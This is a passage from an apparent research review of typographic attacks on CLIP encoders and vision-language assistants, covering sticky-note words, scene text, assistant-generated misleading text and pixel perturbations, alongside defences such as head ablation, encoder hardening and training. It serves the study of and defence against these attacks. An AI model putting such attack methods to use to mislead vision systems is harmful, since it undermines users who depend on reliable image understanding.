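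The researchers found no noticeable relationship between an encoder's size and how much accuracy it lost. Among models trained on LAION-2B, for example, the small ViT-B/16 scored 69.2% and the very large ViT-bigG/14 scored 70.9%. The size of the note had a clearer effect, and accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

### When a CLIP model chooses the training data

One encoder may also pass a weakness to another through data filtering. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to clean a web dataset, keeping the pairs whose image and caption it scores as similar. The CLIP filter for CommonPool used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which scored 40.1% on the handwriting test. An encoder trained on the filtered pairs scored 71.2%, compared with 88.7% for one trained on the unfiltered pool. With a larger architecture and more training data, filtering also lowered accuracy, from 74.7% to 57.6%.

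A plausible explanation is that a CLIP model that responds strongly to text gives high scores to images containing the words of their captions. For example, a book cover captioned with its title would easily pass the filter. A new encoder trained on the selected data could then match images to captions by reading the text in the images. Such pairs are probably common in web data. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites an estimate that half of the images in LAION-2B contain text.

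Shrinking the dataset is unlikely to be the whole cause, since the basic, text and image filters also discarded data, and the resulting encoders were slightly less vulnerable than the one trained on unfiltered data. But the CLIP filter may also change the data in other ways, such as by favouring clearer captions, which might help an encoder learn everything better, including how to read. A stronger test would filter the same pool with two similar CLIP models that differ mainly in their response to text.

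This route differs from inheritance by an assistant because the old encoder is not part of the new system. Replacing the filtering model would help only if the developer selected the data again and retrained the new encoder. The route also complicates comparisons between encoders from different developers, since the same older CLIP model may have influenced the data for both.

### One vulnerable encoder, several assistants

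All the LLaVA models in the study use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. On its own, this encoder scored 33.9% on handwriting, one of the lowest of the 99 results. The table compares it with the assistants.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
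| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

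The LLaVA results are compatible with the idea that a vulnerable encoder exposes an assistant to misleading words, but they also show that the encoder's vulnerability doesn't determine how often the assistant fails. The encoder's zero-shot classifier chose the wrong name in 66.1% of the photographs, and the 34B assistant did so in 15.1%. Even if the assistant erred only where the classifier did, at least 51% of the whole set (roughly 590 photographs) must have misled the classifier but not the assistant.

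As on TypoD, the size of the language model cannot explain all of the variation. LLaVA-Llama3 8B scored 19 points lower than LLaVA-1.6 7B, although their language models are similar in size, and the 13B version of LLaVA-1.6 did no better than the 7B. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than the 34B LLaVA. The assistants also differ in their training data. The score of 33.9% is for LLaVA's encoder before any further training.

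The 34B LLaVA could apparently read better than a smaller version and still choose the object over the written word. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 69.3%, compared with 63.8% for a 7B version with the same encoder. Its robustness differs from that of the lightly trained encoders, which kept their accuracy because they had learned little about written words.

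Gemma 3 shows a similar pattern, with a large improvement only at 27B. Westerhoff and colleagues do not identify its encoder, so their results alone do not show that the language model caused the improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have also not disclosed the encoders of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whose high scores could come from a robust encoder, a better language model, more suitable training or all of these.

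The 2025 preprint of *SCAM* stated that LLaVA models inherit the weakness from their encoders. The 2026 version presents this as a hypothesis to explain the large losses of the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models. It also reports a preliminary test in which replacing the encoder did not clearly improve robustness. The later, more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The results cannot show whether assistants rank in the same order as their encoders, because LLaVA's encoder is the only one identified.

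### Do the same photographs mislead both?

Total scores leave room for very different answers to this question. Let *e* be the share of photographs that mislead the encoder, *a* the share that mislead the assistant, and *o* the share that mislead both. The overlap must satisfy

$$
\max(0,\,e+a-1)\;\le\; o\;\le\;\min(e,a)
$$

If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about *ea*. The table applies these formulas to the LLaVA models, with *e* = 66.1%.

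| Assistant | Assistant misled | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 60.5% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 41.6% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 41.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 42.0% | 8.2% | 27.8% | 42.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 15.2% | 0% | 10.0% | 15.2% |

The published totals for the 13B model are consistent with its errors falling almost entirely on photographs that misled the encoder or mostly on other photographs. A large overlap between the model's errors and its encoder's would be good evidence of matched failure only if it exceeded the overlap with unrelated encoders. Researchers could check whether LLaVA's errors match those of its own encoder more closely than those of a SigLIP encoder with similar accuracy. The photographs and evaluation code are public, so this would not require training a new model.

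The results for handwriting and print provide limited evidence on this question. Printed words misled LLaVA's encoder more often than handwritten ones, yet three of the four LLaVA assistants did slightly better with print. Among encoders with more than 90% accuracy on blank notes, handwritten words misled the encoder on an average of 359 photographs, and printed words also misled it on 341 of these (95%). For the assistants, the corresponding numbers were 325 and 201 (62%).

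Assistants therefore responded less consistently to the same word in two forms. The language model may change which words mislead the assistant, but the inconsistency could also come from chance, since assistants can answer the same question differently each time, or from the order of the options, which the researchers varied. Repeating each question several times would help measure how much of the disagreement is random.

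### Using CLIP to choose misleading words

Wang and colleagues studied particular words rather than total scores, testing whether similarity in CLIP predicts which word will mislead a model about a given image. They started with 579 one-word ImageNet class names and drew five sets of 579 images that a CLIP model had classified correctly. Within each set, they could use each word only once.

One method paired words and images at random. The other started with the images that CLIP had classified most confidently and gave each one the unused word, other than the correct name, whose CLIP vector was most similar to the image's. Choosing words by similarity improved the success rate against CLIP itself by 21% over random pairing.

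The researchers then tested the pairs on InstructBLIP. They printed each word in a white strip above the picture and asked the assistant to choose between the correct name and the printed word.

| How the word was chosen | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 62% | 49% |
| By similarity in CLIP | 63% | 39% |

Words chosen with CLIP lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy by 24 points, compared with 13 for random words. Without printed text, accuracy was similar for both sets of words, which suggests that the CLIP-chosen names were not simply harder alternatives. However, InstructBLIP was only moderately better than guessing even on the unaltered images, and the CLIP model that chose the words was not its encoder. Wang and colleagues describe InstructBLIP's encoder only as similar in structure to CLIP.

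Some successful words were obviously related to the picture, such as "ballplayer" on a photograph of a baseball, and might mislead many systems. Others seem to reflect peculiarities of CLIP's embedding, such as "sidewinder", a kind of snake, which the method chose for a picture of pizza. If these peculiar pairs also worked unusually well on InstructBLIP, that would be better evidence of a common source, but the reported accuracy combines all the pairs.

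### How the question affects the result

Giving an assistant only two options may make it seem more easily misled than it is. The assistant cannot mention both the object and the note, and it may be more likely to choose the wrong option because that option repeats the word in the picture. The handwriting scores are therefore more useful for comparing how models choose under the same conditions than for estimating how often an assistant would make the mistake in conversation.

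Assistants' answers vary more when the questions are open. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the Stroop task from psychology, in which colour words appear in ink of another colour. Contrastive models, the family that includes CLIP, favoured the written word across changes in font size, weight and contrast. The study then tested assistants with questions about the colour of the word in 100 images, 90 of which had conflicting ink. Some assistants named the ink colour, some repeated the word, and some mentioned both. Kosmos-2 always described the written word and never the ink colour.

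The question was deliberately ambiguous, so repeating the word was not necessarily a mistake. In a clearer test, the researchers told Qwen2-VL 7B to ignore the written word and name only the ink colour, and it answered correctly 31.1% of the time. A clear instruction is therefore not always enough to get the right answer, at least from this older model.

An appendix to *SCAM* reports that warning assistants not to be fooled by typographic attacks also left their vulnerability largely unchanged on the handwriting test. This is compatible with the larger gains Cheng and colleagues got by asking for a description first, because the warned assistants still had to give an immediate one-letter answer.

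### Text written to mislead an assistant

Later tests suggest that the kind of text matters as much as the choice of model. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four assistants and two CLIP models on the sticky-note photographs and two other datasets. One of these, SceneTAP, places misleading text where it fits naturally into a scene. For the other, a multimodal assistant generated text to suit each image. Such text may name a similar-looking object or offer a reason for the wrong answer, rather than give the assistant an instruction.

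The table shows accuracy without a defence. For the CLIP models, this is the accuracy with a defence minus the reported improvement.

| Model | Sticky notes, printed | Sticky notes, handwritten | SceneTAP | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.9% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 32.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 53.1% | 70.2% | 40.5% | 23.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 67.6% | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
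| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 86.8% | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.2% | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

All four assistants did better than the CLIP models on the first three tests, but the three open ones did worse on generated text. This shows that robustness to a single wrong word doesn't reliably predict robustness to text in general. A language model may follow a written reason that has less effect on a CLIP classifier, and an assistant wrote the generated text. These CLIP models are not the assistants' own encoders, so the comparison doesn't show which part of an assistant is at fault.

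Lu and colleagues also changed the misleading text in 600 images drawn equally from the three datasets. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 57.1% accuracy on the attacked images and 88.9% on the originals. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while altering or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. Part of the larger gain was predictable because some of those changes deleted the text altogether, but the result suggests that the text's meaning lowers accuracy more than the visual clutter does.

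In a separate test, they replaced the misleading text with words unrelated to both the question and the picture, which brought accuracy close to that on clean images. This result is consistent with an assistant whose language model uses text that seems relevant to the question. Zero-shot CLIP could behave similarly without processing the question, because a word unrelated to any of the captions would do little to raise one caption's score above another's.

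Larger assistants are not consistently more robust in newer tests. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) used RIO-Bench, which asks multiple-choice questions about images containing misleading text. Qwen3-VL averaged 63.0% at 4B, 70.1% at 8B and 65.0% at 30B. InternVL3.5 fell from 58.2% at 8B to 53.1% at 14B, while Gemma 3 rose from 44.4% at 4B to 48.2% at 12B. These scores also depend on how difficult the questions are without the misleading text, so they do not measure how much accuracy each model lost because of it. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest assistants of late 2026 may behave differently.

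## Does repairing or replacing the encoder make the assistant more robust?

Changing the encoder can make an assistant more robust, but the clearest success so far is against small pixel changes rather than misleading written words. Assistants gained little or nothing when researchers switched to an encoder that better resisted written words, or edited encoders to pass on less text, although similar edits greatly improved CLIP's own accuracy.

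Repairing or replacing the encoder is the decisive test of inheritance, because an improvement after changing only the encoder links the assistant's errors to the encoder. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. The language model may be responsible for the errors, but the researcher may also have changed a part of the encoder's output that the assistant doesn't use, or introduced a new fault that cancelled out the benefit.

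### A safer encoder in LLaVA

In an appendix to *SCAM*, Westerhoff and colleagues tried the most direct repair, replacing LLaVA-1.5's encoder. The usual encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14, had lost 65 points of accuracy on their handwriting test. The replacement, a CLIP-family encoder called CLIPA, had lost only 25. CLIPA differs from the original mainly in its training data and procedure, and it was about 3% better on average across 38 other datasets. The researchers then trained a new LLaVA on CLIPA, with the same 7-billion-parameter language model and nearly the same procedure.

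| Test | Original LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with CLIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Object beside a blank note | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Object beside a handwritten word | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss from handwriting, in points | 42.5 | 44.2 |
| Loss from printed words, in points | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| MMBench (general visual questions) | 64.3% | 60.2% |
| TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) | 46.9% | 45.6% |

On its own, CLIPA lost 40 fewer points than the OpenAI encoder, but the assistants built on them lost about the same amount. Results were similar on two smaller collections of photographs with misleading labels. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on one (one more photograph out of 110) and fell by one point on the other.

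One possible reason is that the handwriting test ranked encoders by their pooled embeddings, while LLaVA uses patch tokens. CLIPA may give a word little weight in its pooled embedding and still represent it clearly in the patch tokens. The TextVQA scores support this explanation. The new assistant answered questions about text almost as well as the old one, so its language model was still receiving readable words.

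The new assistant also did worse when there was no misleading word. CLIPA alone recognised 99.6% of the objects beside blank notes, but the assistant built on it recognised 89.7%. The researchers did not tune the training settings for the new encoder, so the projector and language model may have learned to use its output less well. An assistant that receives weaker evidence of the object might rely more on the word, which could hide some of the safer encoder's benefit.

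The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing an assistant's encoder by zero-shot score alone. It is weaker evidence that the encoder makes no difference, because it covers one small language model and two encoders that differ in much more than their response to text. Training took about 18 hours, so repeating the experiment with other encoders is feasible, and the journal version of *SCAM* proposes to do this.

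### Switching off the heads that collect text

Editing an encoder is more precise than replacing it, because most of the network stays the same. *Dyslexify* edits attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. CLIP's vision transformers process a class token along with the patch tokens. The class token gathers information from the patches through these heads and eventually becomes the pooled embedding. *Dyslexify* aims to find the heads through which the class token gathers information about text in the image.

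The researchers had reason to expect only a few. In their linear probes of each layer, information about the object built up gradually, but the printed word became easy to recover quite suddenly in the second half of the network. To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head directed the class token's attention. If $A_t$ is the attention paid to patch *t* and *M* is the set of patches containing text, a head's score for one image is

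$$
\frac{\sum_{t\in M}A_t}{\sum_{t}A_t}
$$

where the lower sum covers all the patches. If text filled two of 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would score 2/14, or about 0.14. Most heads showed no special interest in the text, but a few in the second half of the network had much higher scores.

The procedure then switches off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and keeps a head off only if this improves accuracy on images with misleading text. It stops when ordinary accuracy would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest CLIP model, and no more than about a tenth in any model.

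Across five CLIP models, this edit raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet pictures with a false class name printed on them. Accuracy on the same pictures without added text changed by less than one point. The edit also worked on WhyLesion-CLIP, the skin-lesion model from Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma case study. Misleading text had reduced its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit raised it back to 81.4%.

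The researchers also adjusted the selected heads gradually instead of switching them off. As the class token's attention to the patches through these heads decreased, the printed word caused fewer errors. Together, these results are strong evidence that the heads contribute to CLIP's zero-shot errors.

The edit would probably do much less for LLaVA. It removes the selected heads' contributions to the class token but not to the patch tokens, which LLaVA's language model receives. *Dyslexify* acknowledges this limitation and calls for more research on assistants.

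They also compared their method with a simpler defence that detects text in the image and blurs it. Blurring did better on all five CLIP models. On the second-largest, it reached 79.6% accuracy on images with misleading text, compared with 68.8% for the edited encoder. Blurring should also keep the word out of the patch tokens, so it may suit assistants better, although it takes extra computation for every image. But it would not test inheritance, because removing the word from the image protects an assistant whichever part of it is at fault.

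### Finding text-sensitive heads with random directions

Liu and colleagues developed a faster way to find the attention heads that carry text, and they tested it on assistants. Their method is based on both where a head attends and what it passes on, since a head may attend to a word without passing on much information about it.

For each patch *j*, a head computes a vector $v_j$, the information it could pass on, and an attention weight $A_j$. The head's output to the class token is the weighted sum of these vectors. Finding the part of this output that represents text would normally require training another model to identify meaningful directions. Liu and colleagues instead draw random directions, 16 for every entry in the head's vectors. Most will have little to do with text, but because the vectors have fairly few entries, some should come close to a direction that represents it.

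For a random direction *u*, the strength of the head's output is

$$
F(u)=\sum_j A_j\,(v_j^{\top}u)
$$

The method then asks how much this strength would change if the class token paid slightly more attention to patch *j*. Up to a small change in the attention score, the answer is

$$
r_j=A_j\left(v_j^{\top}u-F(u)\right)
$$

This is positive when the patch contributes more in direction *u* than the current weighted average. Negative values count as zero. If $R_{\text{text}}$ is the average over patches that contain text and $R_{\text{other}}$ is the average over the rest, the head's score for this image and direction is

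$$
\frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}}+R_{\text{other}}}
$$

Suppose there are three patches, and only the first contains text. Their attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values in direction *u* are 4, 4 and 0. The weighted average is 3.2, so the three patches get 0.40, 0.24 and −0.64. Setting the negative value to zero gives averages of 0.40 for the text patch and 0.12 for the other two, so the score is 0.77.

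The researchers average these scores over all the random directions and 1,280 ImageNet pictures with text added in the margins. They examine only the last fifth of the layers and select the heads that score more than one standard deviation above the others in their layer. This takes less than a minute on one GPU. Their mathematical argument is about the chance that at least one random direction matches text, but the selection uses an average over all directions, so the support for the method comes mainly from its results.

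In CLIP, the intervention stops the class token from attending to any patch in the selected heads. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy for five CLIP models. Liu and colleagues produced the *Dyslexify* figures by running that method themselves with the same small share of ImageNet.

| Test images | Original CLIP | *Dyslexify* | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100: objects with misleading labels | 55.1% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
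| Disentangling: objects with sticky notes | 51.3% | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| PAINT: objects with sticky notes | 54.8% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| IN-100-Text: signs and other text added by an image editor | 57.7% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-100: no added text | 81.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |

For individual models and datasets, the gains on images with misleading text ranged from 7.7 to 36.1 points. The selection threshold mattered little as long as it selected enough heads. In one of the larger models, selecting 24 heads instead of 15 gave almost the same accuracy on RTA-100, but selecting only four lowered it from 76.3% to 66.5%.

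### The same idea in newer assistants

Liu and colleagues tested assistants on RIO-Bench, which *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced and which uses photographs that already contain some text. One part of the benchmark adds a misleading word to each photograph and asks which of four objects is in the picture. The word names one of the wrong options, which can be closely or distantly related to the right answer, and is placed to avoid existing text. On these questions, the misleading words reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 93.5% to 73.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 92.5% to 68.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

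Liu and colleagues edited the encoders of seven newer assistants. The table shows their average accuracy on object questions with misleading words.

| Assistant | Original encoder | Edited encoder | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63.0% | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.1% | 71.7% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 1.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2% | 58.5% | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0.0 |
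| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 46.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 1.5 |

These gains are much smaller than those for CLIP, although the paper's abstract calls them substantial. If the newer assistants lose as much accuracy to misleading words as LLaVA-1.5 does, the edit recovers less than a tenth of the loss. Accuracy on images without misleading words changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points, so the edit did little damage. Since accuracy sometimes rose on these images too, part of the small gain on images with misleading words may be unrelated to those words.

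The comparison with CLIP can't establish that the language model causes nearly all of an assistant's errors, because the two sets of experiments differed in other ways. The assistants have different encoders from the five CLIP models, and answering a multiple-choice question about a busy scene is a different task from zero-shot classification. The interventions also differed. Many assistants have no class token, so the researchers scored each head by its output to the first patch token, in the top left corner, assuming that this token gathers information about the whole image. They then set the selected heads' outputs to zero for every patch. If the corner patch is a poor substitute for a class token, the method may have selected the wrong heads.

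Even disabling the right heads might make little difference to the assistant. In CLIP, the selected heads carry information about a word to the class token from the patches where the word appears. Disabling them protects the pooled embedding, but those patches may already represent the word by the last fifth of the layers. A language model that receives every patch token could still read the word from them. This is a conjecture, but it fits both the small gains on RIO-Bench and the nearly unchanged reading ability of the LLaVA built on CLIPA.

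A cleaner test would edit one encoder and measure its zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of an assistant built on it, using the same photographs and answer options. LLaVA-1.5 would be a good choice because its encoder is an unmodified CLIP model. The researcher would need to reduce the patch tokens' response to text in the image, confirm this with a probe, and compare the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Testing the assistant before and after retraining its language model would also help, because the language model may handle edited patch tokens poorly if it has only learned to use the originals.

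### Encoders that resist small pixel changes

Replacing the encoder has worked much better against a different kind of attack. An attacker who knows a model's weights can calculate changes to an image's pixels that a person would barely notice but that cause large errors. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with encoders hardened against such changes, then attacked each complete assistant.

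FARE and Sim-CLIP are CLIP encoders fine-tuned on attacked images while keeping their outputs close to CLIP's. AdvXLCLIP's original training used attacked web images and their captions. AdvXL-G was trained similarly and then hardened further on ImageNet, while the hardened ViT-B/16 was trained only on ImageNet. The table shows results for the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. Question scores are averages over four datasets, including TextVQA.

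| Encoder | Captions: original images | Captions: attacked | Questions: original images | Questions: attacked | TextVQA: original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% | 42.9% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% |
| Hardened ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
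| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% |

All the hardened encoders made the assistant more robust to the attack. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as LLaVA's usual encoder, so its advantage does not come from a larger network. Its training data differ from ordinary CLIP's, as CLIPA's did, but here the improvement is large and appears with several encoders. LLaVA's standard training can therefore preserve at least one kind of robustness when a developer changes the encoder.

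Training the assistant on attacked images did not make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, its average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced both caption and question scores to zero. The same training raised the accuracy of an assistant with a hardened encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, from 25.9% to 30.2% on questions about attacked images. The benefit was greatest when they kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only the later parts of the assistant.

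Measurements inside the assistant help explain why the robustness carries over. With ordinary CLIP, the projected features of an attacked image had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the original. With the hardened encoder and further training on attacked images, the similarity was about 0.95. The language model therefore received almost the same input from an attacked image as from the original.

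Misleading words may differ from small pixel changes because they are a real part of the picture. A small pixel change should leave the encoder's output unchanged whatever the user asks, but a sticky note that reads "taxi" should change it, at least in the patches that show the note, because the user might ask what the note says. If so, the assistant has to decide whether the word is relevant, which is a different problem from keeping the encoder's output stable. This is also a conjecture, since no one has hardened the same encoder against both kinds of attack and compared the results.

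However, according to *SCAM*, an earlier 2025 study by Malik and colleagues found that a hardened encoder also made LLaVA more robust to attacks that use text in images. The encoder may have kept the text from distorting its representation of the rest of the image, but it may also have been worse at reading, which would make the assistant less likely to follow a misleading word. All the hardened encoders in the table lowered accuracy on TextVQA, in one case by more than three-quarters.

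### The cost of an encoder that cannot read

Making an encoder worse at reading is an acceptable repair only when the task does not require reading. In one *Dyslexify* test, CLIP had to match a picture of a word to the correct entry in a short list. The edit lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest. The researchers recommend the edited models for safety-critical uses where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading. That may be true of a skin-lesion classifier, but it is less likely for a general assistant, whose users may ask about menus, forms and road signs.

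This is why Waseda and colleagues designed RIO-Bench to test reading as well as robustness. Each photograph comes with one question about an object and one about text, and each question has a version with misleading text added. For the text questions, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" for a "Stop" sign, and the researchers placed it away from the text the assistant needed to read. A good assistant should ignore text when asked about an object and read the right text when asked about text.

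The table shows four versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The second uses a prompt from Cheng and colleagues that asks for reasoning before the answer. The last two had further training on RIO-Bench's training images.

| Version | Object questions: original images | Object questions: misleading text | Text questions: original images | Text questions: misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
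| No defence | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Reasoning prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Trained on attacked object questions | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Trained on attacked object and text questions | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The prompt did not help this model, although it raised the larger LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on object questions with misleading text from 68.3% to 78.7%. Training on object questions alone almost eliminated these errors but greatly reduced the assistant's ability to read. In the larger model, accuracy on ordinary text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. A test with only object questions would not have shown this loss. Training on both kinds of question gave the same robustness and improved reading.

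The 98% scores probably overstate how robust the trained assistants would be elsewhere. Both assistants did slightly better with misleading text than without it, and they did best when the misleading word was closely related to the right answer, which had been the hardest case before training. In the multiple-choice questions, the added word always names a wrong option, so an assistant could learn to rule out whichever option it sees printed in the picture. This new shortcut would fail if the printed word were correct. The better reading scores may also come partly from extra practice with similar questions. Still, Waseda and colleagues show that an assistant can get better at ignoring misleading words without losing its ability to read.

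LLaVA's encoder never receives the question, so only the later parts of the assistant can use or ignore text in the image depending on what is asked. If information about that text is removed from the encoder's output, the later parts can't use it even when the question requires it.

An encoder that receives the question could be more selective. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image and can represent either the pictured object or the printed word. Instructing it to ignore text made it more robust to false class names printed in the middle of ImageNet pictures. An assistant using such an encoder would need a suitable instruction for each question. If the instruction wrongly told the encoder to ignore text, the language model might not receive the text it needed.

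## Do backgrounds and co-occurring objects mislead assistants as they mislead encoders?

Both CLIP and the assistants built on encoders like it do worse when an object appears in an unusual setting or without the objects that usually accompany it. It is unclear how much of the assistants' decline comes from their encoders, because most studies show only that both do worse. Only one change of encoder clearly helped, and it addressed a different weakness, in which CLIP barely encodes a visual difference.

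Backgrounds and co-occurring objects are harder to isolate than misleading words. A researcher can cover a word and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, but a photograph of a polar bear on grass may also differ from one on snow in pose, distance from the camera and lighting.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, introduced CounterAnimal, a set of 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and, for each animal, compared the backgrounds where one CLIP model did best and worst. They kept only animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

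The table shows how accurately several models choose from ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The first row shows the model used to select the photographs.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own data | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own data | 73.1% | 56.6% |
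| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own data | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, a filtered web dataset | 89.3% | 79.9% |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard backgrounds, so the problem extends beyond the model that selected them. But the supervised networks also lost 10 to 15 points, which suggests that some of the hard photographs are difficult for other reasons. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks to separate the animals from their backgrounds, but the gap hardly changed for some CLIP models, and one still had a gap of about 10 points.

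The choice of test also affects which model looks more robust. ImageNet networks did better than CLIP on CounterAnimal, which contains cases that mislead CLIP. But zero-shot CLIP did better than linear classifiers when Dreyer and colleagues used cues that included known flaws in ImageNet. Larger CLIP models did better in both studies.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested two assistants, giving them 20 possible names for each animal. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% on the easy backgrounds to 30.1% on the hard ones, and MiniGPT4 fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. The paper calls these losses smaller than CLIP's, but the CLIP figures it uses for comparison are identical to those from the test with 1,000 names. LLaVA's own encoder scored 86.4% and 73.1% on that harder test, so most of LLaVA's errors on the easy photographs must have a cause other than the encoder's mistakes. This fits the finding in *Blinded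 by Language* that assistants are 10 to 15% less accurate than their own encoders at tasks such as object recognition. CounterAnimal therefore provides evidence that assistants share the encoders' failure, though there is some doubt about how much of it the backgrounds cause.

Waterbirds, which uses artificial backgrounds, allows a similar comparison. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports zero-shot results for an OpenAI CLIP model. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) gave three assistants a list of waterbird species and asked whether each picture contained one.

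| System | Waterbird over water | Waterbird over land | Landbird over land | Landbird over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 59.3% | 13.2% | 99.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 94.6% | 81.4% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 94.3% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 39.0% |

The wrong background lowered accuracy for all four systems and both kinds of bird. LLaVA's loss on waterbirds was more than twice CLIP's, although LLaVA uses an OpenAI CLIP encoder. Its language model may have added to the loss, or the long question may have made it answer "no" too often. These results again show a shared failure but don't establish that LLaVA inherited it from CLIP, because the two studies asked different questions and did not compare answers to individual pictures.

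### Objects that rarely appear together

CLIP could learn to rely on backgrounds and companion objects because captions often mention certain things together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this idea by counting words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images. They measured the association between two words *a* and *b* by their pointwise mutual information (PMI),

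$$
\mathrm{pmi}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}
$$

where *p*(*a*) is the share of captions that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both words. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, positive if they do so more often and negative if they do so less often. (Qu and Xie scale the shares differently, which shifts every value by about the same amount and leaves the correlations unchanged.)

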